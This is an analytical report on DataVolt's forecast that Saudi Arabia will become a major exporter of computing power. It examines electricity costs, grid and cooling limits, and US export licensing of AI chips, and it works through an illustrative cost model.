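# DataVolt's forecast that Saudi Arabia will become a major exporter of computing power

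## What DataVolt forecast and what exporting computing power means

DataVolt is a company in Riyadh that builds and runs data centres, the buildings that supply computer servers with electricity, cooling and network connections. In August 2026 its chief executive, Rajit Nanda, forecast that within eight to ten years (by 2034 to 2036) Saudi Arabia would be one of the world's largest exporters of computing power, as it is of oil today. Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity of processors to carry out calculations. The current surge in demand for it comes mostly from artificial intelligence. AI models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them.

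Nanda gave the forecast to the magazine Gulf Business, and the Saudi press reported it second-hand. The fullest account is *"داتا فولت": السعودية تراهن على تصدير الحوسبة والذكاء الاصطناعي للعالم* (2026), published on 18 August by the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. Arab News published an English report, *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026), a day later. Both papers put the forecast in indirect speech, so the exact wording may be the reporters' rather than Nanda's. In both, the forecast concerns computing ("computing power" in the English), and the editors added AI in the headline. This small slip matters because renting out machines and selling AI are different businesses that earn different amounts. Al-Eqtisadiah does print a direct quotation about the aim, which is to turn the kingdom into "compute factories for the world" (translated from the Arabic).

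Nanda based the forecast on Saudi Arabia's energy, connectivity and geography. Nanda claims that large Saudi renewable plants generate electricity for about two cents per kilowatt-hour. The kingdom has also invested heavily in submarine cables for nine or ten years, and 17 now land there. Nanda thinks the market completely ignores the geographic advantage, which is that about half the world's people live close enough for a server in Saudi Arabia to respond to them within 120 milliseconds.

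Domestic demand plays a minor part in the forecast. The industry sizes a data centre by its IT load, the electrical power that its servers alone can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Nanda put Saudi capacity at about 300 MW, rising to about 800 MW by 2030 or 2031, and said that the goal went beyond the local market. Nanda also cautioned that training can fix a shortage of skilled staff, but access to advanced chips depends on geopolitics. Relations with the United States currently work in the kingdom's favour, but Nanda said that AI changes so fast that its course is hard to predict. That uncertainty is a good reason to read a ten-year forecast as a statement of direction more than as an estimate.

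### The company behind the forecast

DataVolt is young, and its people come from the power business. In *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, a report for the news site Semafor, Martin (2026) traces it to 2023 and to Vision Invest, a firm that two wealthy Saudi families set up through their companies, Abunayyan Holding and Al Muhaidib Group. Vision Invest had earlier helped build ACWA Power, a developer of power plants, where Nanda was chief financial officer and later also ran investment. DataVolt's chairman at its public launch, Paddy Padmanathan, had been ACWA's chief executive, as Aguinaldo (2024) noted in *Saudi Arabia pivots to ESG-friendly tech*, an article for the trade journal MEED. DataVolt then planned to invest an initial $5 billion in data centres across the kingdom. Aguinaldo attributed the Saudi building boom to the wish to be a global digital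 hub, and also to heavy local use of social media and online shopping and to rules on where data may be kept. Aguinaldo did not mention exports of computing power in that account of the launch.

A year later the company was already presenting itself as international. A press release in the US register of foreign agents, FARA (2025), lists offices in the United States, Uzbekistan, India and the United Arab Emirates. The customers it lists are large enterprises, governments and "hyperscalers", the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run data centres on the largest scale.

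Nanda calls DataVolt an energy company that moved into data centres, and says its name combines "data" for the information and "volt" for the power. By Nanda's count, the wider group has built roughly $120 billion of power, water and green-hydrogen projects in about 15 countries over two decades. Those projects are a record of financing and building large plants, not of selling computing. In *DataVolt*, an interview with Mukaddam, Gray and Salter for the magazine EME Outlook, Nanda repeated the company's slogan, "bring power to the data, not the other way round". Exporting computing power does the reverse, because it brings the data to where power is cheap.

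By August 2026, DataVolt had only about 60 MW of its own capacity, with 48 MW at two sites in Saudi Arabia and 12 MW in Tashkent, the capital of Uzbekistan, for an investment of nearly $1 billion. Al-Eqtisadiah calls this the company's current capacity but also reports that it will come into operation in phases before the end of the year, so at most part of it was running in August. The Tashkent centre has up to $150 million of non-recourse financing, according to News Central Asia's *«DataVolt» привлекла до 150 миллионов долларов США в виде проектного финансирования* (2026), which means that the lenders, a group of development banks, can be repaid only from the project's own income.

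The Tashkent centre had not opened by mid-October. According to *Ma’lumotlar markazini ishga tushirishga tayyorgarlik qanday ketmoqda?* (2026), published on 17 October by the Uzbek state news agency UzA, Nanda met Uzbekistan's digital technologies minister to discuss the last stage of construction and preparations for an opening ceremony. A fifth of the 60 MW was therefore still under construction less than three months before the deadline. Al-Eqtisadiah does not name the two Saudi sites or give a separate date for either. The UzA report adds that IT specialists in Uzbekistan expect the new centre to let their country export computing power to international markets, as DataVolt forecasts for Saudi Arabia.

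Nanda also said that only a few of the 60 MW remained unsold. About 70% of the Saudi capacity goes to AI and the rest to ordinary cloud computing. This is decent evidence of demand, though it comes only from the seller. It is not evidence of exports, because the account does not show whether the buyers, or their users, are in Saudi Arabia or abroad.

DataVolt has a commercial interest in the forecast. It is developing a 1.5 GW campus, 25 times its 60 MW, at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea that is part of NEOM. Three weeks after the August reports, Nanda told Martin that DataVolt would sell the entire campus abroad, that financing for the first building was close, and that "the world is out of compute capacity for the next 10 years". Lenders and customers who believe in a long shortage and a large Saudi share of the supply will accept terms that sceptics would refuse. The forecast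 may still be right, but DataVolt's word is not independent evidence for it, so the case for it has to rest on the electricity, chips, cables and contracts.

### How computing power crosses a border

Saudi Arabia exports computing power when its data centres run calculations that customers abroad pay for. For example, someone in Nairobi might ask a chatbot to translate a contract. The text travels through an undersea fibre-optic cable to a Saudi data centre, where GPUs run the AI model that produces the translation, and the result returns the same way. The computing is done in Saudi Arabia with Saudi electricity, but the payment comes from abroad, so it counts as a service export, just as a foreign tourist's hotel stay does.

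Using a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training, the process of building the model, can also be exported. A developer abroad sends a very large body of text or images, uses thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, and gets back the trained model as a file of numbers. Inference and training place different demands on the cable. A person waiting for an answer notices latency, the delay between sending a request and receiving the reply. A tenth of a second at either end doesn't matter to a two-month training run, but the cable still has to carry the large volume of data.

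In both cases the electricity stays in the country and only data moves. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, made this his central argument at Davos in January 2025. According to Argaam's *Saudi Arabia aims to export data instead of oil* (2025), he argued that the kingdom would not need to send energy abroad, because it could use the energy at home and export the data. Sending electricity across seas and continents is expensive, while sending data through optical fibre is cheap, so the argument makes sense if electricity is a large enough part of the cost of computing.

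Unlike oil, computing power cannot be stored. A producer can keep unsold oil in a tank or in the ground, but an hour of GPU time that nobody rents is lost, and the chip keeps losing value as newer ones come out. Sellers therefore try to sign up customers before they build. Tareq Amin, who runs HUMAIN, the state-backed AI company that is DataVolt's partner at NEOM, told Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, that outside financiers begin by asking who the "offtaker" is, the power industry's term for the customer who commits in advance to take the output.

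### Space, machines and tokens

The phrase "exporting compute" covers three products. The simplest is colocation, in which the landlord provides a building with power, cooling and network connections, and the customer supplies the servers. The landlord charges rent in proportion to the power available, usually under a long contract. The customer pays for the chips and bears the risk that they become obsolete. HUMAIN does a version of this for single large tenants, building sites to suit hyperscalers, which buy the GPUs themselves. Amin put the industry's average cost of building such sites at $11 million to $12 million per megawatt.

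A step up from colocation is renting out GPUs. An AI cloud company owns or leases the chips, installs them in a data centre and charges customers for the time they use. It takes in much more money per megawatt than a landlord does, but much of that pays for the chips and so goes largely to Nvidia. It also bears the loss when machines stand idle. On 22 October 2026 MEED reported a preliminary agreement for Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands, to take up to 50 MW at the Oxagon campus, where it would install Nvidia-powered equipment for its own international customers. DataVolt and HUMAIN would supply the colocation space, and Nebius would sell the computing.

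The third product is the output of an AI model, which companies sell by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. The customer's software sends a question to the model through an interface (an API), and the customer pays for the tokens that go in and come out, without managing any GPUs. The seller has to choose the model, keep the machines busy and compete on price with other sellers of similar output. If the model belongs to someone else, its developer may want a share of the revenue. HUMAIN is in this business too, and Amin described a marketplace built around open models, which their developers let others download and run.

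When a software firm in Berlin pays a token seller, the token seller pays an AI cloud for GPU time, and the AI cloud pays a landlord for space. The landlord then pays for electricity and services its debt. Each seller's price has to cover what it pays the next, so when business is good, the same megawatt brings in the least as rent and the most as tokens. If only the landlord is Saudi, Saudi Arabia earns only the rent as export income, however many people abroad use the machines. DataVolt is the landlord at Oxagon, whereas a headline about exporting AI describes the sale of tokens.

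### What would count as success

Oil exports can be counted in barrels at a terminal, but computing power has no equivalent unit or place to count it. The reported forecast does not define a unit either. Megawatts are the easiest measure and the one developers prefer to announce, but they describe the size of the plant, not how much of it foreigners use. Revenue is closer to the ordinary meaning of "export", but it depends heavily on the product. A country could double its export revenue by renting out GPUs instead of data center space, without adding any buildings.

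For a country that wants to replace oil income, the value that stays at home is a more telling measure than export revenue. As an invented example, suppose a Saudi company rents GPUs to foreigners for $100, spends $60 of it on imported chips and other equipment, and pays $10 to foreign lenders. The kingdom keeps $30. If the company instead rented out only the data center space for $20 and sent $5 of that abroad, the export would be a fifth as large, but the kingdom would keep $15, half as much as before. Ranking countries by value kept could therefore produce quite a different order from ranking them by revenue.

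It is also unclear who counts as a foreign customer. At a February 2026 forum of the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund that owns HUMAIN, Amin said that international clients, including Amazon, already use Saudi data centres (Ismail, 2026, *HUMAIN sets sights on making Saudi Arabia as global AI exporter*). But Amazon may well use a Saudi site to serve Saudi shops and ministries. A foreign company would then pay the rent while the computing stayed in the country, and a fair count of "compute factories for the world" would exclude most of it.

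As for "one of the largest", Saudi officials and executives had been naming various ranks for nearly a year before Nanda's forecast appeared:

- In August 2025 Amin told CNBC that the ambition was to rank third among the world's AI providers, with only the Americans and the Chinese ahead, according to Gad (2025), in *Saudi Arabia aspires to become third-largest AI provider in world*.
- By October that year the goal was third place in AI infrastructure, with six gigawatts of capacity by 2034, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025).
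- In January 2026 the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, spoke of the kingdom as a "global computing platform", a phrase from MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Is the World’s Ideal Partner to Bridge Computing Gap* (2026) with no rank in it at all.
- The February 2026 speech went furthest. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia aims to become world’s largest AI token exporter* (2026) has Amin aiming for first place in tokens, whereas Ismail reported the same speech as aiming for first place in exports of artificial intelligence.

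Nanda had already made a similar claim in a joint announcement with HUMAIN, carried by Zawya, that the kingdom would be "the new destination for global AI training and inferencing". The August forecast therefore came late in a national campaign and was fairly restrained, and its "one of the largest" is a weaker claim than Amin's "largest".

The forecast may also come true without Saudi Arabia ranking third in capacity, because exports exclude the computing a country uses itself. The United States and China have enormous home markets, and a mid-sized country that sold nearly all its computing abroad could rank high among exporters while owning a small share of the world's machines. On a loose reading of "major exporter", fifth or even tenth place would be enough. The comparison with oil suggests a stricter reading, since Saudi Arabia is at or near the top of that trade.

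HUMAIN has come closest to putting a number on this. Fortune (2025) reports that it aims for 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, the early end of Nanda's range. HUMAIN also wanted six gigawatts by that year, which implies a world total of about 100 GW. If the world builds more than that, six gigawatts will be a smaller share, and the kingdom could reach its capacity target without reaching the rank it wants.

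## Cheap electricity and how much it lowers the cost of computing

Electricity is the part of Nanda's forecast with the most supporting figures. Nanda estimates that electricity from large Saudi renewable plants, at two cents per kilowatt-hour, costs 30 to 40% less than electricity from similar projects in China, Al-Eqtisadiah reports. Two cents is a fair figure for midday power from a Saudi solar farm, but it is too low for the electricity that a data centre uses. Even at the correct price, Saudi electricity lowers the cost of AI computing less than one might expect, because the chips cost so much more than the power.

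### What Saudi solar and wind farms charge

Saudi Arabia buys most of its new renewable power through auctions. Developers bid a levelised cost, the constant price per kilowatt-hour that would just cover building and running the plant over its life, and a state purchasing company signs long contracts with the winners. In the round that ended in October 2025, the Emirati developer Masdar won a 1.4 GW solar project at Najran with a bid of 1.10 cents, the second-lowest for solar to date, according to pv magazine's *Saudi Arabia awards 3 GW of solar in sixth renewables tender round* (2025). The energy research firm Enerdata lists three more solar farms from that round at 1.36 to 1.51 cents, and a 1.5 GW wind farm at 1.33 cents, a record low for wind. The solar record, 1.04 cents, is also Saudi, for a project at Al-Shuaiba, according to *AI and Energy* by Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues (2025),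 a study from the Riyadh energy think tank KAPSARC.

Nanda's figure of two cents is higher than all of these, so it is a cautious estimate of generating cost. The comparison with China is harder to check. If two cents is 30 to 40% less than the Chinese figure, that figure must be about 2.9 to 3.3 cents, but Al-Eqtisadiah gives no source for it. The comparison also covers only the cost of generating electricity. Data centres in both countries pay a price that includes the grid and backup plants, so cheaper Saudi solar farms don't show that a factory or data centre pays more in China than in Saudi Arabia.

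The gap with the United States is clearer. S&P Global puts the average American industrial electricity price at a little over 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024. It also quotes a founder of the energy start-up Exowatt, who estimates that American data centres now sign power contracts at 10 to 13 cents. Exowatt aims to undercut those contracts, so the founder has a reason to quote a high price.

### What firm power costs

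A data centre draws almost as much power at three in the morning as at noon, so it needs firm power, meaning electricity available at every hour. But a solar auction price covers only electricity generated while the sun shines.

Supplying electricity around the clock from solar panels and batteries would cost roughly three to four cents per kilowatt-hour. A constant load of one kilowatt uses 24 kilowatt-hours a day. If solar panels serve it directly for nine hours, a battery has to supply the other 15 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of $100 per kilowatt-hour, including installation, the battery costs $1,500. Repaying that over 20 years at 8% interest takes about $153 a year, or about 1.7 cents for each of the 8,760 kilowatt-hours the load uses in a year. The solar farm also has to be larger than the load alone would require, because batteries waste some energy and winter days are short.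 With 30% more panels, the solar part costs 1.4 to 2 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 1.1 to 1.5.

In May 2026, on a panel recorded in Milken Institute's *AI Infrastructure at Scale* (2026), Nanda gave a similar figure for Saudi Arabia, about 3 to 3.5 cents for round-the-clock power "behind the meter", meaning from plants that supply the data centre directly instead of through the public grid. Lucy Heintz of the investment firm Actis had just put power from wind and solar with batteries in India at five cents. Nanda's price is 50 to 75% higher than the two cents in the August forecast. The two figures don't conflict, because the forecast's is for generation and Nanda's is for round-the-clock supply, but a comparison of computing costs should use only the higher one.

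Wind power lowers the cost of batteries because wind can blow at night. DataVolt's centre in Tashkent is designed to use solar power by day and wind by night, and Nanda told Gulf Business that this added nothing to the project's cost. But the Uzbek grid balances the supply, and 12 MW is a negligible load for a national grid. A 1.5 GW load would need backup power plants for windless nights, and somebody would have to pay for them.

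In Saudi Arabia, firm power usually comes from gas. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Saudi Arabia’s Data Centre Expansion*, a law firm's briefing from January 2026, gas still supplies most large users. In some arrangements, the firm capacity must cover the data centre's entire IT load, even with renewables running alongside. The solar farm then saves fuel but doesn't replace the gas plant, so the customer pays for both. The kingdom is still building gas plants. MEES, an energy newsletter, reported in May 2026 that a purchase contract for a new 2.3 GW plant had just been signed, and MEED's *Saudi Arabia opens third round of gas-fired IPPs* (2026) reported in July that the kingdom was seeking more.

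Even with the batteries Saudi Arabia plans to build, most of its data centres will probably depend on gas at night for the rest of this decade. The national target is 48 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage by 2030, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Saudi Arabia Aims to Deploy 48 GWh BESS Capacity by 2030* (2025), and a 2 GWh plant at Bisha started up in early 2025. The state also wants 3 GW of data centres by 2030. With cooling and other overheads, they would draw about 3.9 GW, and running them for 15 hours without sun would take 58 GWh of storage, more than the entire national target. Wind would reduce that figure, but homes and factories need the batteries too.

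### What a Saudi data centre pays

A data centre also can't buy Najran's output for 1.10 cents, which is the auction price the state pays. In the United States and Europe, large technology companies often sign contracts directly with solar and wind farms. Middle Eastern rules generally don't allow this, so data centres must generate their own power or buy it from the state-backed supplier, according to Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*. A data centre that buys from the supplier pays a tariff rather than the auction price.

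Saudi Energy, the national utility, charges a special rate for cloud computing of 18 halalas (4.8 cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to its price list, *Bills and Consumption*. Industry pays 5.3 cents and large commercial users pay 8.5 cents. The lowest rate that might suit a data centre is 3.2 cents, for businesses that use very large amounts of electricity and connect directly to the high-voltage network. The cloud rate is well below the American industrial average but more than twice Nanda's figure of two cents.

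Even the 4.8-cent rate is provisional. Alshehri and colleagues noted in December 2025 that the final tariff for data centres was still undecided. The communications ministry (MCIT) offers "globally competitive tariffs, locked in for 15 years" in its investor brochure, *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (August 2026), but gives no price. Lenders may value this lock as much as a low rate, because their loans have to last through many changes of energy policy. Greenberg Traurig treat the very low prices that Saudi energy leaders mention in public as statements of policy and advise investors to check what each project would actually pay.

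Cheap electricity can also cost the kingdom money that doesn't appear on the data centre's bill. Middle East Eye reports that Saudi Arabia still generates a little more than a third of its electricity from crude and fuel oil, and only about 2% from solar. A barrel of crude holds about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of heat, from which a typical plant makes about 600 kilowatt-hours of electricity. If the barrel would have sold abroad for $70 (again an assumed price), the fuel alone is worth nearly 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a foreign customer who pays 4.8 cents for that electricity is receiving a subsidy. The loss disappears once gas and solar replace the oil, so the profitability of exporting computing depends partly on whether the replacement plants are built before the data centres.

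### A yearly cost model for one megawatt

How much difference does the price make? Take a data centre with one megawatt of IT load running flat out all year. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by what the servers use, is 1.3, so cooling and other equipment add 30%. The yearly bill is:

Electricity cost = 1,000 kW × 1.3 × 8,760 hours × price per kilowatt-hour

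That comes to about 11.4 million kilowatt-hours.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | What the price represents | Yearly electricity cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | Nanda's generating cost | $228,000 |
| 3.5 cents | Nanda's upper figure for round-the-clock power | $399,000 |
| 4.8 cents | Saudi cloud-computing tariff | $547,000 |
| 6 cents | An assumed price at a competing site | $683,000 |
| 8 cents | Approximate US industrial average, 2024 | $911,000 |
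| 13 cents | Top of the quoted range for new US contracts | $1,480,000 |

Lowering the price of electricity from six cents per kilowatt-hour to two saves about $455,000 a year per megawatt, which is small compared with the cost of the building and the machines.

HUMAIN's Tareq Amin says the building costs $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, and Martin gives about $10 million per megawatt for DataVolt's first one at Oxagon. The model uses $11 million spread over 15 years, or $733,000 a year. The machines are harder to price. The ministry's catalogue lists $130 billion of capital spending alongside 3 GW of AI data centres by 2030, or about $43 million per megawatt. It doesn't itemise the sum, but that is far more than a building costs, so it probably includes the chips. Subtracting the building leaves $32 million for chips, servers and the network between them. Better AI chips appear quickly,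 so five years is a reasonable working life for them. Over that time the machines cost $6.4 million a year.

With power at six cents, the total is then $7.8 million a year, and two-cent power cuts it by just under 6%. The true saving is probably smaller, because the model leaves out staff, maintenance and interest. At a 10% cost of capital, the saving falls to about 4%. Servers also rarely draw their full rated power, which reduces the electricity bill but not the price of the chips.

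The $32 million figure may be too high. Alshehri and colleagues list a deal between HUMAIN and the American chipmaker AMD, announced at $10 billion for 500 MW, or $20 million per megawatt. If that price covers everything, the machines cost only $9 million per megawatt and two-cent power saves 14%.

The comparison of six cents with two also uses convenient figures rather than real prices. Paying the Saudi cloud tariff instead of the American industrial average saves $364,000 a year, or between 4 and 5% of the total cost. The comparison that most favours Saudi Arabia, between Nanda's 3.5 cents for firm power and the 10 to 13 cents in new American contracts, gives a saving of 9 to 13%. That helps in a business where customers compare prices, but it is too little to make up for a worse chip or unused capacity. With the model's figures, a data centre that sells 70% of its hours instead of 80%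 has a cost per hour sold about 13% higher, which is enough to cancel even the largest of these savings.

Alshehri and colleagues built a more elaborate model of Saudi costs and reached a similar view. They estimated the lifetime cost of each unit of computing and then varied one input at a time. Keeping the machines busy and buying efficient chips mattered most, and they concluded that further cuts in electricity tariffs would bring "only limited benefits". Doubling the tariff to 9.6 cents raised the cost of computing by at least 10%. If anything, their model overstates the importance of electricity, because they assumed a total capital cost of $10 million per megawatt, which pays for a building with few or no AI chips. They also spread the capital over 15 years, although an operator would replace the chips at least twice in that time.

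### When cheap power matters more

Electricity's share of the cost of computing grows as the machines get cheaper. The table changes only the model's assumption about what the machines cost.

| Machines, per megawatt | Total yearly cost with power at 6 cents | Saving with power at 2 cents |
|---|---|---|
| New, $32 million | $7.8 million | 6% |
| New, half that price | $4.6 million | 10% |
| Fully paid off | $1.4 million | 32% |

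Cheap power removes almost a third of the cost of running machines that have already paid for themselves, so older chips could do undemanding work in Saudi Arabia after they had become too expensive to run elsewhere. But older chips also do less with each kilowatt. By the ratings that Alshehri and colleagues list, Nvidia's latest 2025 design performs about ten times as many calculations per kilowatt as its older A100 system. With those ratings in the model, a calculation on a free A100 would still cost about 30% more than on a new machine if both used two-cent power, and about 80% more if both used six-cent power. Nvidia rates its newer chips on less precise arithmetic, so the real gap is narrower and the A100 might roughly break even at two cents. An H100, which is one generation newer than the A100, costs less than half as much per calculation as a new machine at either power price if it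 is already paid for. Cheap power can therefore extend a chip's working life by some years, but chips of the right age are worth keeping almost anywhere.

Lower chip prices would help the Saudi case. Nvidia's customers currently pay far more for a chip than it costs to make, and if competition brought prices down, electricity would become a larger part of the bill everywhere. This could easily happen within the ten years of Nanda's forecast. The effect of better chips is less clear. If a new chip does twice the work for the same power but costs twice as much, electricity's share of the bill roughly halves.

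Tenants choose the country, and cheap electricity saves a tenant who brings $32 million of machines only a few percent. Electricity is a large share of the costs for a landlord who owns only the building (last row of the table), so cheap power looks like a decisive advantage to landlords such as DataVolt at Oxagon.

The same difference could decide who gets the cloud tariff. To qualify, an applicant must have electricity make up more than 20% of its operating costs, and its average draw over the year must be at least 80% of its peak, according to *Request Electrical Tariff*, a page from CST, the Saudi communications regulator. A landlord passes the cost test easily. An AI cloud would fail it if chip depreciation counted as an operating cost, because electricity is only about 12% of its costs in the model, even at the commercial rate of 8.5 cents. The regulator does not specify on that page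 whether depreciation counts.

### Having power at all

Nanda has a good reply to this, that the price of power matters less than when it arrives. On the Milken panel, Nanda argued that the AI race had become a matter of "speed to power", and that data centres now go wherever they can get reliable electricity on a large scale. The model supports this. Its machines lose about $533,000 of value every month, so if a late grid connection leaves them in crates for one month, the owner loses more than two-cent power would save in a year. A careful owner would delay the order, but would then lose the month's sales.

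Christian Bruch, who runs the equipment maker Siemens Energy, also thinks that Saudi Arabia can supply AI data centres faster than the United States can, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia can power AI data centers at faster pace than US* (2026). Siemens Energy sells turbines and grid equipment, so Bruch knows what is on order but also has an interest in pleasing a customer. Heintz argued more specifically that the United States is relying on gas turbines, whose price has tripled and which now take five years to arrive, whereas Chinese factories can supply solar panels, wind turbines and batteries quickly. This argument is sound for solar power with storage, but Saudi data centres that need new gas plants would face the same prices and delays, since Saudi buyers order from the same few turbine makers.

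The official Saudi timetable for connecting data centres to the grid is less impressive than the rhetoric. In its catalogue, the ministry promises temporary power for construction within six months and a full grid connection in under 27 to 30 months. Alshehri and colleagues put the average American wait for a connection at one to three years, and at more than seven years in parts of Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres. A developer facing the longest waits in Virginia would gain years by going to Saudi Arabia, but one facing an average American wait might gain nothing. DataVolt plans to complete its first building at Oxagon within 13 months. Unless its grid connection was already well advanced when work began, the building could be finished a year before it is fully connected.

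The power shortage also exists in 2026, while Nanda's forecast is for 2034 to 2036. Karl Kuchel, head of infrastructure at Macquarie Asset Management, warned the same panel against assuming that the shortage will last, because chips and cooling will become more efficient and customers will learn to accept a less perfect supply. If Kuchel is right, speed will help Saudi Arabia win long contracts for a few years, after which it will again be competing on a cost advantage of 4 to 13%.

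### Enough plants and enough grid

Saudi data centres may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity by 2030, according to *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, Arab News, 5 December 2026). This is manageable for the country as a whole. MEES reports that peak load rose 3% in 2025 to a record 77 GW, so the new demand equals one or two years of growth at that rate. Alshehri and colleagues expect data centres to use between 10 and 42 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 2.8 in 2024. The upper figure, which would be about 12% of national demand, assumes that developers finish every announced AI project on time.

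The ministry also advertises 12.8 GW of "available power capacity" spread across the grid. If that much were free at all times, the data centres would hardly need new power plants. Most likely, much of it is spare only outside the summer peak, or in places where nobody plans to build, though the catalogue has no detail on either point. A data centre needs power at its own site throughout the year, including during the summer peak.

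Saudi Arabia is running much less renewable power than its plans suggest. Nanda told Mukaddam and colleagues that the country had 6.551 GW in 2024. Enerdata reports that the projects awarded by October 2025 should bring the total to 43.2 GW, and the target for 2030 is 130 GW, about 20 times the 2024 capacity. MEED's *Frontrunners emerge for Saudi Arabia’s seventh solar IPP round* (2026) shows that the next auction round, for another 5.3 GW, was still at the bidding stage in mid-November.

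At full size and with a PUE of 1.3, the Oxagon campus would use about 17 terawatt-hours a year. A Saudi solar farm produces perhaps 28% of its rated maximum, averaged over day and night, so supplying the campus entirely from solar would take about 7 GW of panels, more than the country's total renewable capacity in 2024. This is achievable for one campus, because Saudi developers now routinely build solar farms of over a gigawatt, but several such campuses would compete with the plan to replace oil in the rest of the power system.

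Power plants are a smaller problem than grid connections, high-voltage substations and large batteries, which Al-Kinani names as the main difficulties. MEED's *AI is creating a grid capacity problem* (2026) warned in August that builders are putting up AI data centres faster than utilities can expand their grids. The Saudi utility was building 24 substations and 4,327 km of lines to connect about 34.4 GW of renewables by 2027, according to MEED's *Saudi Arabia to expand grid by 60% by 2030*, and Joudah's *Saudi Arabia upgrading 50% of power grid as demand climbs* (2026) reports that the work extends to half the national grid. The utility switched on 26 transmission substations in 2024, bringing the total to 1,260, but it would have to add about 65 a year to reach the 2030 goal of 1,650 given by Alshehri and colleagues. High-voltage transformers, the main component of a substation, take more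 than two years to arrive.

The cost of grid connections is less of a concern because the state offers to finance part of the infrastructure, but location may be a bigger one. In 2024 Riyadh and Dammam had nearly 80% of the country's data-centre capacity, and Greenberg Traurig point out that clustering large loads on a congested part of the grid creates bottlenecks. Oxagon avoids the congestion on the Riyadh grid, but it needs its own high-capacity power lines on a coast with little existing industry.

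### Heat and water

Summer makes this harder because air conditioning drives the Saudi demand peak, and data-centre cooling works hardest in the same hours. On the Milken panel, Doug Kimmelman, founder of the investment firm Energy Capital Partners, suggested that data centres could give up power for the 10 to 50 worst hours of the year, so that utilities wouldn't have to build plants just for those hours. A training run can pause for an afternoon, but inference for a chatbot with users in Europe can't, and Nanda expects inference to be the main business.

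Heat also reduces the price advantage. Alshehri and colleagues give the average PUE of existing Saudi data centres as 1.5, compared with about 1.1 for AI data centres in cool climates. At those levels, a Saudi site paying 4.8 cents spends as much on electricity for the same computing as a cool-climate site paying 6.5 cents. The yearly model uses a PUE of 1.3, which assumes a well-designed new building, so an average Saudi site would save less than the model shows.

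Evaporating water is a cheap way to remove heat, but Saudi Arabia has no permanent rivers and gets much of its drinking water from desalination plants. Alshehri and colleagues cite an estimate that a small data centre of one megawatt can use 25.5 million litres a year. At that rate, 3 GW would need about 210,000 cubic metres a day, or about 3% of the six to seven million cubic metres of treated water a day that the ministry advertises. The national supply could cover this, so the limits are more likely to be local, where a large campus needs a pipeline and competes for water with a city or a farming district. Closed cooling systems, which recirculate the same liquid, avoid most of the water consumption but generally use more electricity.

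DataVolt plans to cool Oxagon with seawater, Nanda told Mukaddam and colleagues. Water pumped from the Red Sea absorbs the servers' heat through a metal barrier and flows back warmer, so the process uses very little fresh water. The Red Sea is warm in summer, which would be a serious drawback for older data centres that blow chilled air over their servers. It matters less for liquid-cooled machines, because their coolant runs right up to the chips and can work at a higher temperature. Al-Eqtisadiah describes DataVolt as one of the first operators in the Gulf and Central Asia to use liquid cooling on a large scale. However, salt water corrodes pipes and marine life clogs them, which adds maintenance costs. The campus is meant to run on renewable power from the grid, with hydrogen as a second source. Nanda's price of 3 to 3.5 cents was for power that bypasses the grid, so Oxagon's customers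 may pay a different price.

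## Access to American AI chips

Saudi Arabia can build its own solar farms and cooling plants, but it can't make advanced AI chips. HUMAIN and DataVolt's tenants want American-designed processors, and shipping these to the kingdom requires an export licence, which is the US government's permission to supply a named foreign buyer. Unlike an oil exporter, a Saudi exporter of computing power needs American approval before it opens, and again every few years when newer chips make the old ones uncompetitive.

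### Why a Saudi data centre needs a US licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. BIS began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022 to keep them from China. A year later it extended the licence requirement to Saudi Arabia and many other countries, because buyers there could pass the chips on to China. The controls apply to Nvidia's chips even though most are made in Taiwan, because the "foreign direct product rule" covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

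In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and capped the chips that most of them could import. Saudi Arabia fell in the middle tier, with a basic national allowance equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026) points out that Trump dropped it the day he landed in Riyadh, and describes his approach as more transactional than Biden's.

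In July 2025, after the caps were dropped, the law firm Covington warned investors that the H100 and similar GPUs were still under export control. Its *Tips for US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (2025) also warned that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) still had a reputation as places from which chips might be diverted, and told investors to allow for policy reversals.

The rules in force in December 2026 date from 19 November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once while the public could still comment. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. It also restores the earlier licence requirement for three groups of countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Saudi Arabia is in one of them, Country Group D:4, a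 US list of countries that raise missile technology concerns. The kingdom therefore faces no national cap but has no general permission either, and the administration can grant, delay or refuse each licence.

### The authorisation of November 2025

Saudi Arabia got its first large approval to buy American AI chips through diplomacy. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House in November 2025, and the two governments agreed on an AI partnership. On 19 November the US authorised HUMAIN and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS monitors.

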